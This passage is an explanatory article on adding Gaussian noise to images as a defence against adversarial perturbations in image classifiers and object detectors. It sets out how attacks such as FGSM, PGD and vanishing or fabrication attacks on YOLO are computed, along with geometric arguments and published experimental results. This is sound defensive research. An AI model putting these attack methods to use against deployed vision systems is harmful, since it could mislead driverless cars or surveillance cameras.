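# Gaussian noise as a preprocessing defence against adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and object detectors

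## Adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise and object detectors

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. The change can be too faint for a person to see, even when comparing the two images. Image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, are vulnerable to such perturbations. So are object detectors, which put a labelled box around each object in a scene and provide much of the information used by driverless cars, robots and surveillance cameras. One of the simplest proposed defences adds random noise to every image before the model processes it. The hope is that a perturbation depends on exact pixel values while the look of a car or a pedestrian does not, so that a modest amount of noise breaks the attack and leaves the image usable. Whether this works depends on how many attacks the noise undoes and how many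 true detections it removes.

### Computing a perturbation

An ordinary colour image file stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each number runs from 0 to 255 in steps called grey levels. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial perturbations in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly labelled photograph that would make AlexNet, an early deep classifier, give it a different label of their choice. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average change was about 1.7 grey levels (0.0065).

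Random noise causes far fewer errors than computed perturbations of a similar size. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on six models using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Computed perturbations averaging 15 to 36 grey levels (0.058 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale), depending on the model, made every model misclassify every image. Random noise of 25.5 grey levels (0.1) gave error rates between 0 and 18.3%. The 18.3% is not evidence that noise did harm, because that model already got 21.2% of its training images wrong without noise.

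Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's problem in its usual form:

find the δ that maximises L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights and y the correct answer. Training minimizes the loss L, which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attack budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ.

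A budget limits the size of a perturbation δ, which can be measured by its L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The two can differ greatly. In a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, changing every value by 8 grey levels gives an L∞ norm of 8 and an L2 norm of about 3,100 (12.2 on the 0–1 scale). Changing only the values in a 50-by-50 square, by 200 each, gives an L∞ norm of 200 and an L2 norm of about 17,300 (68 on the 0–1 scale).

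A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and so can compute gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. A black-box attacker, who can't see the weights, can send images to the model and observe the outputs, or can compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target. Perturbations often transfer between models in this way. Szegedy and colleagues found that a sizeable fraction of theirs also fooled networks with a different design or different training images.

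The cheapest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by exactly ε in that direction in one step, regardless of how steep the slope is. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving its pixel values by a single grey level. They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an FGSM perturbation shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of one grey level, it is about 5.9.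 FGSM was designed to be fast and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride α and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π denotes projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range after each step. The search usually begins at a random point inside that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*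 (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### Adding the noise

Gaussian noise consists of independent random values, one for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About 68% of the draws lie within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. The plain defence, single-draw noise, draws one set of values n, adds it to the image, runs the model once and returns the result. On an attacked image the model therefore receives

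x + δ + n, where each entry of n comes from N(0, σ²)

and on a clean image it receives x + n. The defender does not know which case applies, so the noise falls on both. The method needs no retraining and almost no computing time, which explains most of its appeal.

The two pixel scales cause confusion here, since one paper's σ = 0.25 is much stronger noise than another's σ = 25.

| 0–1 scale | 0–255 scale | For orientation |
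| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 1 | the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold |
| 0.031 | 8 | a typical L∞ attack budget |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | the random noise in the MNIST comparison above |
| 0.25 | about 64 | a quarter of the way from black to white |
| 0.5 | about 128 | half of the way from black to white |

σ and ε are also different sorts of quantity. The budget ε is a hard ceiling on every pixel, whereas σ is a typical size that about a third of the noise values exceed. At σ = 64 a typical noise value is eight times the largest change that an attacker with a budget of 8 can make.

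An attacker with access to the model may or may not know about the noise. A fixed attack uses an image computed against the undefended model and not adjusted for the defence. An adaptive attack takes the noise into account from the start. A defence can work well against fixed attacks and fail against adaptive ones, so any report of success needs to include the kind of attack used.

### How a YOLO-style detector produces boxes

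YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in a single pass through one network. The original version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015), divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, giving 98 candidates per image. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height and a confidence score. Training pushes that score towards zero where there is no object, and towards the candidate's overlap with the true box where there is one. For each cell, the network also estimates the probability of each class, such as car, dog or bicycle, given that an object is present.

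*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) moved to three grids of different resolutions, with three boxes per cell on each. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a separate score for each class. The final score for a class is its class score multiplied by the objectness score, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" score of 0.8 has a final "car" score of 0.72.

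Most candidate boxes contain no object of interest, so the detector applies two filters. The confidence threshold discards every box whose final score is too low. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps the car, which scored 0.72. If noise in the image lowers the car's objectness to 0.6, its final score falls to 0.48 and the detector discards it, even though the box is still in the right place and "car" is still the leading class.

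Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates, since several neighbouring candidate boxes often fit the same object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box.

Newer versions change some of this. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, in which the dense output consists of 8,400 candidates, each with four box coordinates and one score per class, but no separate objectness value. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on non-maximum suppression, but the default output path in YOLO26 skips it and returns at most 300 boxes. The design still uses a confidence score, so a true box can still fall below the threshold.

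### Scoring a detector

Evaluators judge a predicted box by comparing it with a box that a person drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. A prediction counts as a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a real object exceeds a chosen threshold, commonly 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. An object that no prediction matches is a false negative.

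Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a small test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes labelled "car", listed here from the highest score to the lowest:

| Score | Matches a car at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
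| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector outputs the first four boxes, and its precision and recall are both 0.75. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. The first two cars each contribute 0.25 × 1.00, the third contributes 0.25 × 0.75, and the fourth, which the detector never finds, contributes nothing, so the AP is 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.51 for pedestrians and there were no other classes, its mAP would be 0.60.

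These figures are hard to interpret without the IoU threshold. If the box scored 0.60 is the one shifted by 20 pixels, it fails at a threshold of 0.75, and the AP for cars drops from 0.69 to 0.50 even though the detector has not changed. The gap can be as wide in practice. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Redmon and Farhadi reported an AP of 57.9% for YOLOv3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 33.0% averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

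Another weakness of AP, which Redmon and Farhadi complained about, is that it depends only on the ranking of the boxes within each class. If noise halved every score in the table, the order would stay the same and the AP would still be 0.69, but the detector would output no cars at a confidence threshold of 0.5. A detector in use runs at a fixed threshold, so any account of how much noise harms detection should report recall at that threshold alongside mAP.

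### Attacks on detectors

An attack on a classifier makes it give the wrong label, but an attack on a detector can cause several kinds of error. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects. A fabrication attack makes it report many objects that are not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the boxes roughly in place but changes their labels, for example from stop sign to umbrella. Winter and colleagues also list rarer aims, such as shifting the boxes or slowing the detector down.

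Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, used one method to build all three main kinds of attack. They held the detector's weights fixed, unlike in training, and adjusted the image in ten PGD-style steps of about 2 grey levels each, with an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels (0.031). The attacks differ only in their goal. The vanishing attack lowers the loss for a scene with no objects, the fabrication attack raises the loss measured against the detector's own output on the clean image, and the mislabelling attack lowers the loss for the original boxes with the wrong labels.

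Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark that customarily uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, from 83.43% to 0.31%. Their fabrication attack reduced it to 1.41%, and their mislabelling attack to 1.73% or 4.58%, depending on the wrong class targeted. The vanishing and fabrication scores are similar even though vanishing destroys recall and fabrication destroys precision. Chow and colleagues also computed a single "universal" vanishing perturbation that an attacker can prepare in advance and add to any image. It was weaker but still reduced mAP to 14.16%.

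All of these perturbations change the whole image faintly. An adversarial patch makes large changes to a small region, and an attacker can often print it and stick it on a wall or wear it on a shirt. Patches are usually visible and are not limited to a small L∞ budget, so the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) excludes them as a different threat. The difference also matters for noise, because a σ of 25 is about three times the size of an 8-level perturbation but small compared with a patch that changes pixel values by 200.

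A fair test of the defence therefore needs to run the same detector on clean and attacked images, each with and without noise. The attacked images show how much the noise helps, and the clean images show how much it hurts. Measuring only the benefit can mislead, because most images that reach a working detector are presumably clean. If noise restored 50 points of recall on attacked images and lost 5 points on clean ones, average recall would improve only if more than one image in eleven was under attack. An operator might accept lower average recall anyway if missing a single stop sign is bad enough.

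## What added noise does to an adversarial perturbation

The case for single-draw noise rests on four premises:

1. The attack depends on a fine alignment between the perturbation and the model.
2. Noise of moderate size breaks the attack's effect.
3. The model still works on images with that much noise.
4. The attacker has not planned for the noise.

Experiments are needed to determine how well a model works under noise and whether attackers plan for it. Alignment and breakage depend partly on geometry, and even a very simple model shows a good deal about them.

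*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), a paper on models that take images and text together, conjectures, as is usual, that adding Gaussian noise should disrupt the attacker's optimisation and weaken the attack. It reasons that an attacker tailors the perturbation to one input and pushes the model along the few directions to which it is most sensitive, while Gaussian noise pushes equally in all directions. This description of the attack and the noise is accurate, but it doesn't follow that the noise weakens the attack, because noise spread over 150,528 directions puts very little of its strength into the one direction the attack uses.

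### A linear model

An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. A successful attack moves the point across a boundary.

The simplest classifier is a linear model with two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. Its boundary is perfectly flat. On an attacked image with added noise, its score is

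w·(x + δ + n) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ + w·n

The attack contributes w·δ with or without the noise. The noise adds a random term, w·n, which has mean zero and is as likely to help the attacker as the defender. The defence can only work if w·n is at least comparable in size to w·δ.

Suppose the image is again 224 by 224 pixels in colour, with d = 150,528 values, and all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, an FGSM attack with budget ε moves the score by ε·m·d. The contributions of the noise have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a standard deviation of only σ·m·√d. The ratio is

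(ε·m·d) / (σ·m·√d) = ε√d / σ = 4 × 388 / 32 ≈ 48

for an attack of 4 grey levels and noise of σ = 32. With weights of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the attack moves the score by 23.6 and the noise typically moves it by 0.49. The attack wins easily even though the noise on a typical pixel is eight times as large. For the two to be equal, σ would have to be about 1,550 grey levels, which is six times the full range from black to white.

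The attack needs some alignment, since a random pattern of 4 grey levels would typically move the score 388 times less than the aligned one, but the alignment can be crude. If the attacker gets the sign right for only 60% of the pixel values, the net effect is a fifth of the full attack, which is still nearly ten standard deviations of the noise. The effect shrinks to the size of the noise only when about 51% of the signs are right. Adding noise to the image afterwards does not undo the alignment.

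### Attacks that only just cross the boundary

Noise can still restore the correct label when the attacked image lies only slightly beyond the decision boundary. This distance can be much smaller than the total shift, because many attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works and stop almost as soon as the label changes. The noise then moves the image back across the boundary in about half of all draws.

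In the linear model, this advantage disappears very quickly as the attacker moves the image past the boundary. In the table, σ = 32 and the extra change is how much the attacker alters every pixel value after reaching the boundary.

| Extra change per pixel value (grey levels) | Distance past the boundary (standard deviations of the noise) | Draws that restore the right label |
| --- | --- | --- |
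| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.08 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.16 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12 | practically none |

One extra grey level is enough to protect the attack from the noise. Raising σ brings the share of restored labels closer to half but never above it, because a flat boundary always leaves at least half of the noisy points on the attacked image's side.

The noise also affects both sides of the boundary equally. A clean image one standard deviation inside the correct region is misclassified in 16% of draws, as often as an attacked image one standard deviation outside it is classified correctly. In a linear model, then, noise can't help attacked images more than it harms clean ones. If it does in practice, the cause must be a property of real networks that the linear model leaves out.

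### Where real networks differ

The most important difference from the linear model is that real boundaries curve. In the linear model, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has any effect. At σ = 32, this component is typically 32 grey levels long, while the whole noise vector has an L2 norm of about 12,400, so almost all of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary.

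Sideways movement matters when the boundary is curved. Moving a distance L along a surface that bends with radius R takes the surface away from a straight line by about L²/(2R). A perturbation of 4 grey levels per value has an L2 norm of about 1,550. Suppose it carries the image that far into the wrong region, and the region is rounded like a ball. Setting L to the noise length of 12,400 and the gap to 1,550 gives a radius of about 50,000. A radius about four times the noise length is therefore enough to put most noisy copies back outside the wrong region. This is a slight bend, since over a distance equal to the perturbation's length, the surface would depart from a flat plane by less than 2% of that distance.

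The argument from the decision boundary's curvature is probably the best theoretical one for the defence, but it requires the boundary to curve around the incorrect region. Because the noise goes in all directions, its effect depends on the average curvature, and curvatures in opposite directions cancel. Where the boundary curves around the correct region instead, the same noise pushes clean images into error.

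The size and shape of the error regions also affect how well noise works. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, compared error regions of equal volume but different shapes. Noise works best when the region is a thin filament, because almost any random step from a point inside it leads out. It works worst when the region is a compact ball around the attacked image, because a random step usually stays inside. The paper concludes that noise protects against thin filaments but fails against large clusters. Even when noise moves the image out of the error region, a classifier with a thousand labels can still assign it another wrong label.

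Averaging the model's score over all possible draws of noise shrinks ripples in the score but leaves steady slopes unchanged. If the score contains a ripple that repeats every ℓ grey levels along some direction, averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies its height by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). At σ = 32, a ripple that repeats every 50 grey levels nearly vanishes, one that repeats every 100 keeps 13% of its height, and one that repeats every 1,000 keeps 98%. Averaging therefore removes the average effect of attacks that exploit small irregularities in the model, but not of attacks that follow a long, steady slope. Randomized smoothing bases its guarantee on this kind of averaging. A defence that draws noise only once uses a single sample from this average, so its answer may be wrong even when the average is right.

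The defence should work well if error regions are thin or rounded and poorly if boundaries are close to flat, and researchers can measure which is the case.

### How flat the boundaries are

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a label with the length needed in a random direction. They proved that, for a linear model, the random perturbation must be about √d times as long because, as in the worked example, a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along any chosen direction. They also proved that nearly the same holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

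Fawzi and colleagues also studied cases in between, where the attacker can search for the best perturbation but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. They predicted that the shortest successful perturbation there would be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full space of d dimensions. They tested this on four classifiers, including two large networks trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), with subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one, which can still be hard to see. They also built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It was invisible in the image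 and changed the label to "Pineapple". This is evidence against the idea that an attack depends on very precise alignment.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to Gaussian noise. For a linear model with two labels and 150,528 input values, their bounds imply that noise must be roughly 130 to 430 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label in 1% of draws.

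These results explain why networks that fail on tiny adversarial perturbations can withstand much larger random ones. They support the premise that the model still works under noise, but count against the premise that noise breaks attacks. If a flat boundary makes it hard for noise to move a clean image out of its region, it makes it equally hard for noise to move an attacked image back.

The measurements are not conclusive, because they cover fairly short distances. A search through 1% of the dimensions reaches about ten times the length of the shortest perturbation, but random noise in all d dimensions has to reach √d times that length. A slight curve in the boundary has much more effect over the longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the curvature for such large networks, so they relied on two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where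 several classes meet.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the flat picture at the full length of the noise. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a model gets wrong. For a linear model, μ fixes the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 25.5 (0.1), and its nearest error is about 59 grey levels (0.23) from the original image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy at that σ is about 1,410 grey levels (5.54) away, over twenty times as far. A model can therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still have an error very close to the original image, even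 if the error region has no strange pockets or filaments.

Ford and colleagues checked this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a linear model, though the fit is loose in individual cases. In one CIFAR-10 slice, the adversarial error lay at 41 grey levels (0.159) instead of the predicted 21 (0.081), and in one ImageNet slice it lay at 48 (0.189) instead of the predicted 63 (0.246). In both slices, the errors found by random noise and by PGD lay in the same connected error region, whose edge looked almost straight.

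The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of the normal distribution, implies that if any model errs on a share μ of noisy copies, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 32 and a 1% error rate, this is a Euclidean distance of 74 grey levels, or about 0.2 of a grey level per colour value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. The noisy image therefore still has adversarial perturbations of its own, and the defender relies on the attacker not knowing which noisy image the model will receive.

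### Adding noise to attacked images

Both sets of measurements start from clean images. The regions around attacked images matter more for the defence, and the evidence from those regions is more favourable to adding noise.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 attacked images for each of three classifiers by searching for small perturbations. They added Gaussian noise to each attacked image and to its clean original, 100 times at each strength, with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation to change the classification of every attacked image, so these images were not isolated points. But the clean originals kept their classification under stronger noise than the attacked images did. A defender could exploit that gap by choosing a σ large enough to change the classification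 of many attacked images but small enough not to affect that of most clean ones.

For OverFeat, the ImageNet network tested, noise about as strong as the perturbation usually left either all the noisy copies of an image with its label or none of them. The flat model can explain why the copies of an attacked image all keep the wrong label. With about 146,500 inputs, an attack that overshoots the boundary by just 1% of its length lies nearly four standard deviations beyond it, so almost no draw of noise changes the label back. The model can't explain the cases in which every copy of an attacked image switches, which require a boundary that curves away.

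Cao and Gong found stronger evidence of the same kind in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017). They sampled 1,000 points from a small cube around each image and took the most common label. The noise was uniform instead of Gaussian, with a maximum of about 5 grey levels (0.02) on CIFAR-10. An attack that searched for the smallest L2 perturbation producing any wrong label succeeded every time against the plain network, but on 16% of the images against the vote. Such a vote could never restore the right answer in a linear model with two labels, so the network must have correctly labelled most of the region around the attacked images where the vote did restore it.

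The same experiments show how much the defence depends on the attack stopping at the boundary. The attack has a confidence setting, which makes it continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen amount. With a high enough setting, the version that aims for a particular wrong label again succeeded every time, but its perturbations were on average twice as long on CIFAR-10 and 70% longer on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still very faint, because the original ones averaged under one grey level per value. The increase mattered more on MNIST, where Cao and Gong found that many of the stronger perturbations made the digit hard for people to read too.

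Even an attack that takes little compute can overshoot the decision boundary by accident. FGSM does not minimise the size of its perturbation, and on CIFAR-10 the vote lowered the success rate of its targeted version only from 72% to 50%. The vote lowered the success rate of the attack that minimises the L2 norm from 100% to 2.6%. Cao and Gong suggest that larger perturbations move images further from the boundary. Noise can therefore undo an attack more easily when it changes the image less, even though such attacks are usually considered better.

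*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) argues that attacked images lie near decision boundaries and so react more strongly than clean images to small changes. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in medical images, where adding mild Gaussian noise to an image attacked with weak FGSM moves the prediction back towards the original class and almost always restores it.

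Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite for PGD attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. They measured how far random noise moved the model's internal representation of an image. Under small noise, the representations of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones, and they moved more only when the noise was larger. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". A likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, using all its steps to raise it as far as the budget allows. This tends to carry the image well inside the wrong region.

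With a PGD budget of one grey level, Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 2.7% over 16 datasets. Adding uniform noise of up to 4 grey levels raised it to 3.9%. With a budget of 4 grey levels, accuracy was below 0.1% with or without the noise. The noise was too weak to help much against the attacks or to reduce accuracy on clean images, which stayed at about 61.5%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the noise, so an attack can survive noise it was not designed for if it is stronger than it needs to be to fool the classifier without noise. The experiment is only weak evidence about noise with σ = 32, because uniform noise of up to 4 grey levels has a standard deviation of only 2.3.

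### A bound that holds for any classifier

In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add noise to a clean image and its attacked version, then calculate how differently any classifier could treat the two, without considering shape. If the noise makes the images nearly indistinguishable, no attack can change the output much.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take a draw u from the first distribution, compute the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the first than under the second, and average over all draws. For a clean image the draw is u = x + n. The Gaussian density falls off with squared distance, so the logarithm is

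( ‖u − x − δ‖² − ‖u − x‖² ) / (2σ²) = ( ‖n − δ‖² − ‖n‖² ) / (2σ²) = ( ‖δ‖² − 2n·δ ) / (2σ²)

The term n·δ averages to zero, which leaves

divergence = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm. Passing both images through the same classifier can't increase this divergence, whatever the classifier does. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two: by at most the square root of half the divergence.

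The last step concerns the classification margin, which is the probability that the model gives the right label to a noisy image minus the probability of the most likely wrong label. An attack can lower the first and raise the second, so it can reduce the margin by at most twice Pinsker's limit, or √(2 × divergence). The right label is certain to remain the most likely one if

divergence < ½ × margin²

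The margin here is measured on noisy copies of the clean image. If the model labels 90% of those copies correctly and assigns the most common wrong label to 5%, the margin is 0.85 and the limit is 0.36. A perfect model has a margin of 1, so the limit can never exceed 0.5. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the most common answer over many draws, so a single draw can still be wrong.

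For a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of 4 grey levels per value and σ = 32, the divergence is

150,528 × 4² / (2 × 32²) = 1,176

which is more than 2,000 times the largest possible limit. Taking the square root of twice the divergence gives ‖δ‖/σ ≈ 48, the same number as in the linear example. The condition is really just that ‖δ‖ must be smaller than σ times the margin. At σ = 32 this allows a change of at most 0.08 of a grey level per value. Zhang and Liang likewise obtained useful guarantees on ImageNet only for budgets below 0.1 of a grey level.

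The bound is vacuous at ε = 4, meaning that it excludes nothing. Noise may still work there, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The condition has to cover the worst possible classifier as well as the network in use.

The large divergence still means that the two distributions of noisy images hardly overlap, so someone who knew x and δ could tell almost every time whether a noisy image had been attacked. The noise hides the perturbation from a human eye but leaves nearly all the information about it in the image. The linear model with weights aligned to δ, for example, responds to that information. No theorem that covers every classifier can therefore guarantee safety at this budget and σ. The smoothing theorem gives a tighter guarantee than this one, but it also expresses protection in multiples of σ.

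Any protection at ordinary attack budgets must come from the particular network's curved decision boundaries or small error regions, or from an attack that stops too early. Some networks seem to provide such protection. In Zhang and Liang's ImageNet experiments, plain Gaussian noise at σ = 32 raised accuracy under attack at budgets from 1 to 4 grey levels, where their bound gives no guarantee.

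## Image classifiers against attackers who ignore or cannot see the noise

Single-draw noise is most likely to work against fixed attacks, computed on either the undefended model or a different one, and against black-box attackers who can only send queries, because the noise affects every answer they receive. Noise helps in all these cases, but how much depends heavily on the attack.

### Perturbations computed on the undefended model

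Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried noise about a year after Szegedy and colleagues reported the problem. They assumed at first that error regions were small, so random noise would move an attacked image out of them. They attacked four small MNIST networks with a version of Szegedy and colleagues' search, which made each network misclassify at least 99.6% of the digits. They then averaged each network's predictions over 20 noisy runs. With σ = 25.5 (0.1) at the input and at every hidden layer, a convolutional network recovered a little over 35% of the attacked digits and lost about three points of accuracy on clean ones. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, recovered 56% on the same network with a similar loss of clean accuracy. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the error regions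 were fairly large and that the perturbations consisted mostly of fine detail, which a blur removes.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a measure for this kind of test, the destruction rate. It covers only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack:

destruction rate = (attacked images labelled correctly after the transformation) / (all these attacked images)

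If 100 attacked images fool the model and it labels 40 of them correctly once noise is added, the destruction rate is 40%. The measure leaves out the noise's effect on clean images, so it shows only the benefit.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. They compared FGSM with two iterated attacks. One repeats the FGSM step, moving each pixel value by one grey level at a time. The other takes similar steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterated perturbations. FGSM perturbations survived most often and least-likely-label perturbations least often. These results fit the idea that attacks break because they are finely tuned to the model only if FGSM, the crudest of the three, is hardly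 tuned at all.

Kurakin and colleagues also printed attacked images and photographed the prints with a phone. In randomly chosen images, this destroyed 12.5% of the FGSM perturbations and 72% of the least-likely-label ones. They repeated the test using only attacked images that the model had misclassified with a probability of at least 80%. The share destroyed fell to 5% for FGSM but rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-label attack. Each figure comes from about 100 images at most, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain. They suggest that iterated attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that don't survive the camera. A model's confidence in a wrong label therefore doesn't reliably predict how much disturbance the attack can survive.

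Cao and Gong, whose vote over 1,000 random points was described in the previous section, widened the cube from which those points are drawn in small steps for as long as accuracy on clean validation images held up. This gave noise of up to 76.5 grey levels (0.3) on MNIST, fifteen times the limit on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as without the vote.

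The vote protected against some attacks much better than others. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of an iterated attack aiming for a particular wrong label from 100% to 29%, but an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot still succeeded 78% of the time. When any wrong label counted as success, the iterated attack succeeded on 85% of images and FGSM on all of them. Cao and Gong also simulated an attacker who runs several L∞ attacks on the plain network and keeps the smallest perturbation that fools the vote. This attacker always succeeded on CIFAR-10, with an average L∞ norm of 1.8 grey levels (0.007) instead of the 1.3 (0.005) needed without the defence. The attacker needs enough access to the defended model to check which candidates work, but doesn't need to know how the defence works.

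A vote needs 1,000 runs of the model per image. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested a single draw of noise per image. They added uniform noise of up to 25.5 grey levels (0.1 on a 0–1 scale), with a standard deviation of about 15, to ImageNet photographs and ran MobileNet, a small classifier, without retraining it. The attacks included DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the model, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Cao and Gong had also used and which searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

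| Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1% | 35% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0% | 56% |
| DeepFool | 11% | 69% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 0% | 67–68% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest L∞ norm | 0% | 77–80% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest L2 norm | 3–10% | 79–80% |
| None (clean images) | 70% | 64% |

The ranges cover two choices of target label. Accuracy on some attacked sets is higher than on clean images, presumably because attackers start from images that the model labels correctly. Accuracy on clean images with added noise was measured on only 200 photographs, so its margin of error is about as large as the six-point loss.

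These are good results for a defence that takes so little computation. Noise raised accuracy by 65 points averaged over all the attacks and lowered it by six points on clean images, so it would improve overall accuracy if more than about one image in twelve were under attack. If all the attacks were FGSM, the threshold would be about one in seven. Noise weakened FGSM the least, as Kurakin and colleagues also found with a different model and different noise.

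### Perturbations computed on another model

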